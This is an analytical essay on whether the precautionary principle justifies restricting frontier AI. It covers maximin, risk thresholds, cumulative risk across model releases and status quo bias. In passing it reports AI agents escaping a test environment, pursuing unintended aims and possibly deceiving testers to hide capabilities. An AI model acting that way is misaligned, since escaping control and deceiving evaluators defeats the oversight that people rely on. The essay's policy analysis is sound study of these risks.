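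The examples in Sunstein's *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002) are harder to dismiss because many of them describe ordinary effects of regulation. Lengthy testing protects patients from bad drugs, but it also keeps good drugs from people who need them. A country that gives up nuclear power will probably burn more coal. The expense of a rule can also harm health, since poorer people tend to be less healthy. A stricter American limit on arsenic in drinking water would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved as few as six lives annually. The lowest estimate Sunstein cites is one death for every $7 million of regulatory spending, so the rule could have killed nearly 30 people a year. At a higher estimate of $50 million per death, it would have killed four. Sunstein does not endorse any of these figures, and he notes that in the worst case arsenic might have been killing more than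 100 people a year under the existing limit. His argument requires only that the rule might cause deaths, because a possible serious harm is enough to trigger the strong principle.

A halt to AI could have all three effects. Patients might die of diseases that AI would have helped to cure. Careful companies might stop while careless ones carried on elsewhere. Slower growth might leave poor people less healthy than they would have been. Anyone who defends a halt with the strong principle has to explain why these risks do not trigger the principle as well, though the risks do not show that a halt would be a mistake.

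Douglas points out that the precautionary principle still gives usable advice when some options carry a serious risk and others do not. He thought enhancement was unlikely to meet this condition, because he saw serious risks on both sides. A ban limited to superintelligence, like the one Miotti proposes, has a somewhat better chance of meeting it, since scientists could keep using weaker systems to look for drugs and vaccines. Its supporters would still have to show that the ban would not simply leave superintelligence to whoever ignored it.

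Many people find the strong principle sensible despite its serious flaws. Clarke's explanation is that they apply it to a proposed action and never think of applying it to the alternative. Sunstein adds several psychological causes. People mind losses more than they value equal gains, trust nature more than it deserves, and focus on vivid dangers while overlooking less striking ones. During the sniper shootings around Washington in October 2002, residents took many precautions, some of which involved extra driving and probably increased their risk. These biases do not all favour restriction, though. One suggestion is that free-market opponents of regulation give too much weight to profits they can already see and too little to a distant danger such as an AI that overthrows its makers.

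Everyday caution can also make the principle look more coherent than it is. The philosopher Per Sandin describes a hiker who declines to drink from a mountain stream because there might be a dead reindeer in the water. The hiker seems to follow the principle without being paralyzed. Clarke replies that the hiker may be weighing the alternatives unconsciously, as people often do in ordinary decisions. This is plausible, since the hiker would presumably drink if he were close to collapsing from thirst.

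### Clarke's dilemma

In 2005, Clarke turned the objection into a dilemma for people who invoke the precautionary principle to halt or restrict research in AI, nanotechnology and genetic engineering. Clarke argued that any version of the principle strong enough to support significant restrictions contradicts itself, because it also forbids those restrictions, while coherent versions are too weak to support them.

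The mild version is too weak in Clarke's sense because it only requires officials to include uncertain dangers in their assessment, which a proper cost-benefit analysis does anyway. If the analysis then favours a restriction, the costs and benefits justify it, and the principle has only ensured that officials counted those dangers. Someone who wants to halt AI research therefore still has to argue that the dangers outweigh the benefits.

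The philosopher Daniel Steel thinks critics underrate the mild version. In his view, it rules out any decision method that leads to inaction merely because the evidence is uncertain. A cost-benefit analysis that can't begin without numerical probabilities would be such a method, and for many AI risks nobody has reliable numbers. The history of regulation supports Steel, because officials have repeatedly cited lack of proof as a reason to do nothing. But his reply does not fully answer Clarke, because it gives a government a reason not to wait for reliable numbers but no way to decide whether to test AI systems, slow their development or ban them.

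### Should risks count for more than benefits?

A rule that gives extra weight to risks seems to avoid the dilemma, because it has a definite effect on decisions without forbidding every option. Douglas raises two difficulties for this rule.

The first problem is that a lost benefit may itself be a risk. Suppose an AI project is expected to save 1,000 lives and cause 400 deaths. If we count risks double, the 400 deaths weigh as much as 800 and the project still goes ahead, but if we count them triple, they weigh as much as 1,200 and it does not. Cancelling the project, however, would expose 1,000 people to death from disease, and it is natural to call that a risk too. The extra weight then applies to both options. Doubling gives 800 against 2,000, the same ratio as 400 against 1,000, so the precautionary principle makes no difference. It can change the decision only if we can separate causing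 a loss from failing to provide a gain.

The other difficulty is explaining why risks deserve the extra weight. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Stephen John argues that a government's duty not to harm its population is stronger than its duty to do good, so a regulatory decision that leads to harm is worse than one that leads to a missed benefit. Many people make the same judgement in private life, where they think poisoning a stranger is worse than not curing one.

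For AI it is less clear which decision does the harm. A government that permits a dangerous project does not usually build the system itself, whereas one that bans it uses force to stop people who might have found a cure. Douglas makes a similar point about enhancement, arguing that prohibition is the more active step given the liberal presumption of liberty. A defender of giving risks extra weight could reply that third parties have a claim not to be killed, while patients have no claim to a cure that nobody has invented. That is a better argument, but it depends on people's rights rather than on a general difference between risks and benefits.

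The Commission instead gives public health more weight than economic considerations. Sunstein objects that a tiny improvement in health would not justify an enormous expense, and that large expenses can themselves damage health. The Commission's rule would help a regulator weigh a risk of death from AI against an AI company's profits, but not against the risk of death from diseases that AI might cure.

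Even if both difficulties can be solved, someone has to choose the weight. Hans Jonas, an early advocate of precaution, wrote that we should give "the prophecy of doom" greater heed than the prophecy of bliss, but he did not say how much greater. With any finite weight, large enough benefits could outweigh the harms, so the opponent of AI still has to estimate the benefits.

### The case for innovation and the defenders' reply

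Sunstein thinks the principle gives no guidance, but its critics in technology policy fear that governments will follow it and hold back a valuable technology. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, made this case in its 2019 report *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. ITIF objected to policies that treat AI as too dangerous to allow at all, to allow unless proven safe, or to allow without strict regulation. The harms it listed included slower and more expensive development, higher prices, weaker economic growth and a loss of ground to China. ITIF instead proposed an "innovation principle", which holds that most innovations benefit society and pose only modest risks, so governments should encourage them and add safeguards where necessary.

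This is reasonable as a generalisation about past technologies, but it supports a permissive policy on frontier AI only if frontier AI resembles most innovations, which people who fear extinction deny. The report also predates today's systems. Its co-author Daniel Castro complained of policies built around "hypothetical worst-case scenarios". An AI breaking out of its testing environment was still hypothetical in 2019, but OpenAI's agents have since done it, though with little damage. Most of the harms on ITIF's list, such as higher prices and fewer choices for consumers, are far less serious than a mass killing. The possible loss of national security is more serious.

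*The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, makes a more recent version of the innovation case and objects to the form of regulation. It traces the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act to the precautionary principle. The act sorts AI applications by expected risk, and high-risk ones must pass rigorous testing before they reach the market. The paper argues that such frameworks suit older systems for analysing large data sets but not large language models, and that governments should regulate specific applications case by case. This may well be the better approach for a medical chatbot or a program that screens job applicants. But it would do little about dangers that arise inside a company during training or testing, before the model has any specific application.

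Defenders of precaution reply that the principle need not be as crude as the version Sunstein attacks. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which draws on Steel and Alan Randall, they argue that his objection assumes that any risk triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and of not acting are about equal. But most formulations mention serious harm, and in many historical cases the danger was much greater on one side. A sensible principle can compare the dangers on both sides and require that a precaution not increase the overall threat. The Wingspread statement already calls for an examination of all the alternatives.

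The reply succeeds against the charge of paralysis. In the invented case of the AI disaster and the pandemic, a government that compared the two dangers would let development continue, and if the probabilities were swapped, it would halt development. Sunstein accepts that a principle that weighs the risks against each other would be sensible, though he regards it as a substantial revision. He has also proposed a version limited to catastrophes.

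The comparison also needs a standard of evidence. The ethicist David Resnik argues that we should take reasonable measures against threats that are both serious and plausible. He counts a threat as plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, such as a precedent or a good fit with what we already know, even if we think it very unlikely. Turner and Hartzell argue that if the standard of evidence is too low, the principle again covers Manson's far-fetched catastrophes, but if it is too high, the principle no longer applies to the uncertain dangers that motivated it.

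Applied to AI, the comparison doesn't clearly favour either side. Extinction would be far worse than any delay in medicine, but there is less evidence that AI would cause it than that people will go on dying of disease. How many of those people AI would save is also a forecast. A government that made the comparison could still reasonably decide to restrict frontier AI, but it would have had to consider the harm the restriction might do, which the strong principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

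## Precaution limited to catastrophes, applied to AI

The strong precautionary principle forbids nearly every option, because nearly every option carries some serious risk. Several writers have tried to avoid this paralysis but keep the principle's caution by limiting it to catastrophes and stating exactly when it applies. If one of these versions succeeds, a government could restrict frontier AI without estimating all the technology's possible benefits.

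### Three narrower principles

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a "core" precautionary principle on maximin, a rule for choices in which nobody knows the probabilities. The rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) quotes Gardiner's illustration, in which option A brings you either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin selects B, because a slap on the wrist is better than a bullet. The rule cannot forbid every option, because it only ranks them against one another and at least one must rank first.

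As a general rule, though, maximin is far too cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of one option that yields 7 or 6 and another that yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner therefore restricts the rule with conditions from John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice. He would apply it only when nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably, when we care little for gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and when the options we reject could have unacceptable outcomes. The outcomes must also be realistic. His everyday example is buying insurance. He thinks climate change fits too, and that disputes about climate policy are really about whether the conditions hold. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disagrees, arguing that the practices of navigators match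 our intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's single principle does.

Sunstein had attacked the strong principle as paralysing. His *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle — and Managing Fear* (2005) proposes replacing it with an Anti-Catastrophe Principle for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. Regulators may then do best to identify the worst-case scenarios and choose the approach that eliminates the worst of them. By 2024 he had moved closer to Gardiner, arguing that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are not hugely different, and following maximin does not cause very large losses.

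Daniel Steel's version is more flexible. It uses the structure of harm, evidence and response that Manson described. Policymakers choose a safety target, then the least demanding standard of evidence that still yields coherent advice. Steel also requires the precaution to be proportionate, by which he means consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the same version of the principle would not also forbid it, and efficient if it is the least costly of the consistent precautions.

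Suppose a government wants to prevent any event that would kill a large part of humanity, and treats a credible scientific account of how such an event could happen as enough evidence to act. An adviser recommends a worldwide ban on training frontier models, backed by air strikes on illegal data centres. If there is an equally credible account of how the strikes could start a nuclear war, the recommendation fails the test of consistency. The government might then consider compulsory outside inspections or a treaty without military enforcement. If both would meet the safety target, it should choose the cheaper one.

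Steel's requirements answer half of Clarke's dilemma, because a precaution that passes the consistency test can't be forbidden by the same principle that recommends it. But the efficiency requirement only compares the downsides of different precautions, not whether the safety target justifies them. Cures lost by restricting AI can rule out a precaution only if the government counts them as the relevant kind of harm. Millions of cancer deaths over decades are certainly a catastrophe in one sense, but they are not an event that kills a large part of humanity. Much of the argument about whether to restrict AI would therefore become an argument about which safety target to choose, and Steel's two requirements give little help with that choice.

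### Do Gardiner's conditions hold for AI?

Gardiner's principle is the most precise of the three, so it is the easiest to test. AI satisfies its condition about probabilities fairly well. Sunstein sees no basis for saying whether the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent. Some economists deny that this kind of ignorance exists. Milton Friedman held that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, because their choices reveal how likely they think it is. Sunstein replies that we could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, but that this wouldn't show that the dogs never face real uncertainty.

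Complete ignorance is rare, however, and a rough range is sometimes enough. If a government could establish that superintelligence has between a 5 and a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, building it would have a positive expected value if the benefit were worth more than a quarter of the loss, and a negative one if the benefit were worth less than a nineteenth. The government would be unable to tell whether the expected value was positive or negative only if the benefit fell between those figures. But no government has established such a range, and informed people's estimates differ far more widely.

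Caution may also be justified when the probabilities are known. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes dislike of unknown probabilities from risk-avoidance, which holds that worse outcomes deserve more attention even when we know how likely they are. It argues that risk-avoidance is the better foundation for precaution. This seems right for extinction, because someone horrified by a gamble with everyone's life would hardly feel better on learning that the chance of losing was exactly one in twenty.

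Gardiner requires outcomes to be realistic, which rules out fantasies, and Hopster notes that everyone who works on the precautionary principle seems to accept some such limit. Sunstein finds this puzzling, because anyone who can dismiss an outcome as unrealistic must know something about its probability after all. This puzzle can be answered, because we can know that one danger is negligible and still have no idea whether another has a 2 or a 40 per cent chance. The argument that AI could cause extinction has a stated mechanism, and OpenAI's agents have already pursued aims their developers did not intend, so the danger is hard to dismiss as a fantasy.

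Extinction is also plainly an unacceptable outcome. But maximin recommends giving up superintelligence only if the worst outcome without it is better than extinction, which is less obvious. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might also end humanity. If so, the worst outcome is extinction whether or not anyone builds superintelligence, and maximin does not favor either option. This holds even if superintelligence is the more likely cause, because maximin does not depend on likelihood. A defender of Gardiner would have to argue that the other causes of extinction are unrealistic, or add a rule for breaking ties.

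People who fear AI and people who long for it disagree about whether it meets the condition on gains. Rawls imagined someone who cares "very little, if anything" for what he might gain above the guaranteed minimum. Gardiner thinks climate policy comes close enough to meeting this condition, because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. The condition is much harder to meet for AI, which Amodei expects to cure most major diseases and some enthusiasts expect to cure ageing as well. A woman of seventy who shares that hope does not see her present prospects as a comfortable minimum, because without a cure she will probably die within a few decades. By giving up the gains from AI, she would lose most of the life she might have had. Sunstein likewise objects that eliminating the worst cases of AI would mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and money.

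He adds that where the condition holds, the principle is close to trivial. If avoiding a possible catastrophe costs a dollar, people will pay it without needing the principle. Governments argue about expensive precautions, whose costs people care about.

Defenders of the principle can reply that gains need only matter little compared with the catastrophe. The economist Jonathan Aldred interprets the condition roughly to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no possible gain can outweigh them. Even a cure for ageing might then matter little beside extinction. But this seems to rule out accepting any extra risk of extinction, however slight, for any benefit, however great. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) finds such a view too implausible to discuss seriously, and uses AI as his example. He observes that most people who have heard the warnings still welcome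 AI research because they hope for fewer road deaths and more accurate diagnoses. Steel and others have since developed models that rank catastrophes above all ordinary losses. In a later paper, Stefánsson argues that any such model must lead to cyclical choices, paralysis, or extreme conclusions from the smallest possible difference in value.

Another reply is that few restrictions give up the gains permanently. A six-month delay postpones progress by six months, and a ban limited to superintelligence still lets doctors use weaker systems. These measures come closer to meeting the condition about gains than an end to all AI research does, although patients who die during a delay lose everything they stood to gain. But maximin does not support a short delay, because six months of extra testing makes extinction less likely but still possible, so the worst outcome is the same. Strictly applied,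 the rule favours only measures that eliminate the worst outcome, and these sacrifice the most gains.

A related rule, minimax regret, does count lost benefits. For each way the world might be, we work out how far each option would fall short of the best one available, and then choose the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Suppose extinction has a value of −1,000, safe superintelligence +100 and life without superintelligence 0. Not building superintelligence has a shortfall of 100 if it would have been safe, and building it has a shortfall of 1,000 if it is lethal. Under this rule we should therefore not build it, and the same is true for any benefit below 1,000. This is a reasonable argument for restriction, and it requires no probabilities, but it does require an estimate of how good the benefits are compared with how bad extinction is. Someone who expects a cure for ageing and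 an immense future may put the benefit above 1,000, and under the same rule she should favour building.

Sunstein ends by judging that strong protective measures are reasonable when an unknown probability of genuine catastrophe makes it imprudent to wait and learn. He doesn't claim to derive this judgement from any rule, and he includes AI among his examples. If we turn out to have taken too many precautions, he writes, "well, so be it". That attitude is sensible when a precaution is moderately expensive, but less so when it might lead to millions of deaths.

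### A legal duty to regulate

The arguments so far concern what a government may reasonably do. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a duty under international law to regulate AI because of the risk of extinction. They note that most experts who warn of an existential threat do not call it probable, but say the risk is unclear and so nobody can discount it. Yet the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI cover threats to safety, democracy and human rights, among others, and do not directly address human extinction.

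Druzin and his co-authors argue that the precautionary principle has grown from a rule of environmental policy into a general principle of international law, and that it covers any existential risk to humanity. They combine it with the right to life, which they say obliges states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them. If both claims are correct, a state cannot excuse inaction by saying that scientists still disagree about the danger, and the basic legal framework for controlling AI already exists, even without a treaty on extinction.

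Both parts can be challenged. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact content of the precautionary principle, and a state that regards it as only a policy guideline would deny that it creates duties. The right to life is a stronger basis because it gives the people at risk a claim against their own governments. But patients also have a right to life, and a government might defend a permissive policy by citing the deaths it expects AI to prevent.

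The duty would also be quite modest. It is based on the principle that uncertainty is no excuse for delay, the mild version that Clarke thought too weak to support significant restrictions. A state might comply by requiring tests and emergency plans, and would not obviously have to ban anything. The argument adds a reason why governments are not free to ignore the subject, and it rests on a risk that Druzin and his co-authors describe only as "non-zero".

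### How small a probability is too small to count?

Almost everything has a non-zero chance of ending in disaster. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that even crossing a street could set off a global catastrophe, just as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to set off a world war. He would not worry about an AI model that had one chance in 10^30 of ending civilisation, so the limit of acceptable risk must lie somewhere above that.

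Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone is too high for comfort. With about 8 billion people alive, it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. He gives this figure serious weight but does not treat it as decisive. Multiplying a tiny probability by a vast loss is the kind of reasoning that made Pascal's wager notorious, and it quickly produces extreme results. If we include the 10^16 future people who might live on Earth by one estimate, the same risk amounts to 10 billion expected deaths. With larger estimates, which assume that our descendants settle other galaxies, even one chance in 10^30 can yield trillions, so taking these calculations literally would rule out everyday acts such as crossing the street.

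In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed that each of us name the highest probability of extinction we would accept in return for continued AI development. He called this number a person's Faust parameter, after the scholar who sold his soul for knowledge. He gave his own as 2 per cent, because humanity faces many other threats and AI might save us from them. Among people now alive, a 2 per cent risk amounts to 160 million expected deaths. Häggström does not give a Faust parameter of his own, but he judges the present risk to be at least 10 per cent and far above what he would accept. He thinks developers should have to demonstrate that the risk is small before they deploy a model.

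A limit is useful only if someone can tell whether a project exceeds it. In the 1940s, physicists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, wondered whether a nuclear explosion might start a chain reaction in the air and end life on Earth. Three of them concluded that this was very unlikely, but they ended their report by acknowledging that the argument was complex, that it lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and that further work was "highly desirable". The report is dated 1946, after the project had exploded its first bomb in July 1945. We now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, but Häggström stresses that the people in charge did not know this when they went ahead.

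He finds an uncomfortably similar passage in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which said that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and acquire resources, but that further research was needed. AI developers are in a worse position than the physicists, who could at least calculate from a theory of nuclear reactions. Even a careful calculation may be wrong, and that possibility can account for nearly all of the risk. Suppose a safety team concludes that a model has one chance in a billion of causing extinction, but there is one chance in a thousand that the team has made a serious mistake, in which case the true risk is 1 per cent. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000, or about 10,000 times the team's figure.

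The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Kelly Bets On Civilization*, gives a reason that does not depend on maximin for treating extinction differently from other losses. He was replying to Aaronson, who had argued that activists who obstructed nuclear power helped cause climate change by leaving the world dependent on coal and oil. Alexander agrees about nuclear power and thinks technology in general is an excellent bet, but he also thinks one should never stake everything on a bet, even an excellent one.

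Alexander's example is a gambler with $1,000 who guesses coin flips correctly 75 per cent of the time and can double or lose whatever she stakes. If she stakes everything on each flip, she has about $7,600 on average after five flips, but a 76 per cent chance of having nothing. The Kelly criterion, a betting formula, sets her stake at half her money each time, so that she can recover from a loss. Alexander then imagines ten technologies with even odds of going well or badly. If they are like nuclear power, a few people die in accidents and everyone else prospers, but if each of them could kill everyone, humanity has one chance in 1,024 of surviving all ten.

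Alexander does not rule out ever taking such a risk. He considers a world in which nobody ever tries to build AI depressing, and he accepts that even the first vaccination carried a minute chance of disaster. His example shows why a risk that looks tolerable once may be intolerable if taken repeatedly, but it does not establish where to set the limit.

### When every step is safe enough

A precautionary principle with a threshold can give different results depending on whether it is applied to AI systems one at a time or all together. The philosopher Johanna Thoma raised this problem for precaution in general, and Vredenburgh applies it to AI in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*. Each new system may add very little to the danger, so a regulator who considers one system at a time has no reason for caution and may even find that the expected benefits require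 going ahead. But the same principle may require a halt if the regulator considers all the systems together.

Suppose a regulator refuses any model with more than a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction, and each new frontier model has a 0.1 per cent chance, independent of the others. Every model would comply with this rule and be approved. But the chance that humanity survives *n* releases is 0.999 to the power of *n*, so the total risk exceeds 1 per cent with the eleventh release and reaches about 4.9 per cent with the fiftieth.

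If each release carried Aaronson's full 2 per cent risk, the chance of survival would be 0.98 after one release, about 0.82 after ten, and below one half after thirty-five. Häggström likewise warns that if 2 per cent were acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6 and GPT-7, and for each new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. This objection applies to anyone who uses Aaronson's figure to approve one model after another, but not to his own proposal, which concerned AI development as a whole.

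Treating the risks as independent is a simplification that could overstate or understate the total risk. If all the models share one training method, and the only danger is a hidden flaw in that method, fifty releases may be hardly more dangerous than a few. But later models will be more capable, which could make them riskier. If the first release carries a 0.1 per cent risk and each one after it is 5 per cent riskier than the one before, the fiftieth carries a risk of only about 1.1 per cent, but the total risk across all fifty is about 19 per cent.

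Vredenburgh doubts that a careful regulator would notice the total risk rising and stop in time, because the threshold is probably vague. Nobody can say exactly how much risk is too much, so one more release never seems to make the difference between acceptable and unacceptable. She adds that neither scope is obviously correct, and that politicians who have been short-sighted about climate change will probably choose the narrow one for AI.

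Stefánsson shows that the problem is not just carelessness. He examines principles that allow some trade-offs between catastrophic risk and ordinary benefits, as most defenders of precaution want. Such a principle must disregard some risks as too small to avoid forbidding everything, and he considers two ways of doing so.

One option is to ignore small differences in risk. For example, three models, each more useful than the last, might have risks of 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8 per cent. A rule that disregards differences of less than half a percentage point lets us prefer the second model to the first and the third to the second, because each step adds only 0.4 points. But the third is 0.8 points riskier than the first, so precaution requires us to prefer the first. Our preferences are then circular, and we have no best choice.

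The other way is to ignore any risk below a fixed threshold. This avoids the circle, but Stefánsson proves that the rule can permit every part of a policy while forbidding the policy as a whole, even when the parts do not affect one another. In his example, a planner deciding which chemicals farmers may use cannot safely judge each one when a farmer applies for it. She would have to make a single decision covering every chemical for which anyone might ever seek approval, which is not feasible. AI regulators would face the same problem, since they would have to consider models that nobody has yet designed.

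These proofs assume that we can at least say which of two outcomes is more likely, so they do not refute precaution under complete ignorance. Steel accepts the results and concludes that a defender of precaution must give up some of the standard principles of decision theory. That position is consistent, but it has a significant drawback because regulators have to make decisions one at a time.

Weighing expected harms against expected benefits largely avoids the problem because it involves no threshold. If the benefits of each release outweigh the risk it adds, the benefits of the series outweigh its total risk, provided that the benefits of later releases do not shrink. But the regulator then has to estimate those benefits, which precaution was supposed to make unnecessary.

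### A budget for the whole series

The natural remedy is to set one limit for the whole series of releases and let each release use up part of it. If humanity accepted a total risk of 2 per cent and expected fifty equally dangerous releases, each could carry a risk of about 0.04 per cent, or one chance in 2,500. A model with a 0.1 per cent risk would use up two and a half shares, so its developer would have to make it safer or leave room for fewer later releases. The exact limit would be somewhat arbitrary, as speed limits are, but it would give the regulator a definite point at which to stop approving releases.

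Legislators are in a good position to adopt such a budget because they usually set policy for many models at once. When they write a licensing law, they have to consider the whole series of models it will cover. A company's board, deciding whether to release one product, will naturally consider only that product.

The practical difficulties are severe. Nobody knows how many frontier models there will be, and a regulator who plans for fifty when there are two hundred will use up the budget early or exceed the limit. Rival companies and countries would have to share one budget, and if it went to whoever applied first, each would have a reason to hurry. A budget renewed every year would again let small risks accumulate, since a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent adds up to about 9.5 per cent over a century.

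Measurement is the worst of these problems. A regulator cannot count a risk of 0.04 per cent against the budget unless somebody can distinguish it from a risk of 0.4 per cent, and current methods are far too imprecise for that. Häggström points out that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will encounter in use, and that a model capable of deceiving its testers may conceal what it can do. A budget might still be useful as a rough check, because it would force developers to estimate the risk they were adding, and a regulator could reject an application without a serious estimate.

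Rather than rely on a budget, some people would prefer to continue developing AI until an accident persuades the public to stop. Societies have learned to control many technologies through such experience. Vredenburgh notes that an AI accident would have to be severe enough to bring about a ban but not so severe that it ended humanity, and no one can ensure that. A regulator who kept safety rules weak in the hope of a useful accident would also be treating the accident's victims as a mere means of protecting everyone else.

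Even a workable risk budget would need a total, and Aaronson's reason for choosing 2 per cent is relevant to setting it. Suppose that humanity has a 3 per cent chance of being wiped out by other causes, and that AI would remove that danger entirely but add a 2 per cent danger. Accepting the risk from AI would then lower the total chance of extinction from 3 per cent to 2. If AI removed only a third of the other danger, accepting the same risk would raise the total to about 4 per cent. A limit on the risk from AI therefore depends on how dangerous we think the world would be without AI.

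## The reversal test and status quo bias

Anyone who sets a limit on the risk from AI has to compare a future with superintelligence to a future without it. The future without it looks more like the world we know, so we may judge it too kindly. Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, denies that it is a "risk-free baseline", because people would still die of disease and old age, and other dangerous technologies would still arrive. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) suggested that much of the opposition to human enhancement may come from status quo bias, which they define as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the present state of affairs.

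### The evidence for the bias

Bostrom and Ord review a survey of two groups of electricity customers in California, one with much more reliable service than the other. Researchers asked each group to choose among six combinations of reliability and price, with one labelled as the status quo. Of the customers with reliable service, 60.2 per cent chose to keep it and only 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of the customers with unreliable service, 58.3 per cent chose to keep it and 5.8 per cent chose the reliable service.

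Some of this difference may be rational. A household that has lived with power cuts for years may have bought a generator and a gas cooker, and so care less about reliability. Bostrom and Ord accept that bias is hard to prove from any single study. They rely on a large body of research in which experimenters ruled out many other explanations, such as the trouble of switching.

They also distinguish the bias from attachment. In another experiment, researchers randomly gave students either a decorated mug or a large chocolate bar for filling in a questionnaire, then let them swap. About 90 per cent kept what they had. The students may have grown fond of their gifts, which is not a mistake. But someone judging whether a policy would be good for society can't defend her judgement in the same way, because she is supposed to do more than report what she is fond of.

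Status quo bias seems to come partly from loss aversion, which, according to Sunstein, also makes the strong precautionary principle attractive. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When one programme would save 200 people for certain and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72 per cent chose the certain option. When they described the same certain option as 400 deaths, only 22 per cent chose it. Most reforms bring both losses and gains, so people who give losses extra weight will tend to leave things as they are.

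This research gives reason to suspect status quo bias in debates about technology, but it doesn't show that any particular critic has it. Critics could also reply that enthusiasts are biased towards new things. Bostrom and Ord wanted a way to settle such disputes without trading accusations of bias.

### The reversal test

Suppose scientists develop a safe and affordable genetic treatment that raises intelligence. Critics have predicted that cleverer people would be more easily bored, more competitive or better at inventing weapons, and concluded that the change would do more harm than good. Bostrom and Ord suggest asking whether it would be good to lower everyone's intelligence by an equally safe method. Nearly all the critics would think that bad too. They are then committed to the rather odd view that people now have just the right amount of intelligence, so that a little more or less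 would make things worse.

Under the reversal test, people who think that changing some quantity would have bad overall consequences should consider changing it in the opposite direction. If they think this would also be bad overall, they need to explain why the present value is better than the values on either side of it. If they can't explain this well, we may suspect them of status quo bias.

The reasoning behind the test can be shown with a graph of *f*(*x*), which is how good the overall consequences are when the quantity is *x*. Let *x*₀ be the quantity's present value. If the curve is rising at *x*₀, a small increase would improve the consequences, and if it is falling, a small decrease would. Both changes make the consequences worse only if *x*₀ is at a peak. Most curves have few peaks, so it would be a coincidence for *x*₀ to be at one unless something had put it there.

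This argument shifts the burden of proof but refutes nothing by itself. The current value may already be optimal, and the test does not show which direction would be an improvement. Bostrom and Ord give the example of making everybody four inches taller, which their test would not support. The change has no obvious benefit, and people would have to redesign clothes, buildings and vehicles, so a critic can easily explain why she opposes a change in either direction.

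A critic can also avoid the burden by welcoming the opposite change. Sandel appears to think that parents should have less influence over their children's traits than they have now, so he does not claim that the present amount is best. The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the US government, was in a weaker position. It worried that much longer lives might be worth less, and wondered whether people already lived too long. It then said that it did not want shorter lives and did not regard the present lifespan as ideal, but never explained why longer and shorter lives would both be bad.

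### Four ways to meet the burden

One explanation is that evolution has already found the best value. The human heart is probably about the right size for the human body, because natural selection would have worked against people whose hearts were much too large or too small. Bostrom and Ord doubt that this holds for intelligence, because reading, arithmetic and long concentration on abstract material matter far more today than they did to our ancestors on the savannah.

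Another argument for keeping the status quo is that the transition would cost too much. Few people doubt that the metric system is better than American units, yet the United States may be right not to adopt it, because the cost of converting could exceed the benefit. A critic can make this argument without believing that the present situation is best. For increases in intelligence, Bostrom and Ord answer that society would pay the costs once, for instance by rewriting school curricula, and enjoy the benefits permanently.

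A critic may also argue that if the gains from a change are probably small and the losses could be very large, it may be prudent to leave things alone, even when we doubt that they are at their best. Bostrom and Ord reply that uncertainty includes the chance of unexpected benefits. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an extinct relative of modern humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or humour. So uncertainty counts against a change only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains. Higher intelligence might also protect us from dangers such as pandemics.

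The last explanation relies on a person-affecting view, on which we have no general reason to create people whose lives would be better than ours. A radical enhancement might also turn someone into a different person, which could be bad for the person she used to be. Bostrom and Ord point out that children's minds change enormously as they grow up, and that nobody thinks this is bad for them. For smaller changes, they note that it would be foolish to lower one's own intelligence by eating lead paint. Anyone who agrees needs to explain why becoming slightly cleverer would not be good for her.

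### The double reversal test

Critics and supporters may still disagree about how large the risks and transition costs are, and status quo bias can affect their estimates too. Bostrom and Ord therefore designed a second test based on an imaginary disaster.

In one thought experiment, a poison gets into the water supply, and nobody can remove it or find other water. It will cause mild brain damage and make everyone less intelligent. Scientists have just developed a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by enough to cancel the damage, and surely people should take it. Many years later, the poison is about to disappear from the water. If nobody does anything, people will become more intelligent than they were before the disaster, because the therapy will still work and there will be no damage left to cancel. It seems absurd to pour fresh poison into the water to prevent this.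 If it is good to let intelligence rise in this case, it is hard to see why it would be bad to raise it by the same amount in a world that never had the poison.

We first imagine that a natural factor threatens to move some quantity in one direction, and ask whether it would be good to intervene to keep the quantity where it is. If it would, we then imagine that the factor is about to vanish, and ask whether it would be good to undo the intervention. If it would not, there is a strong initial case for intervening even if the natural factor never appears.

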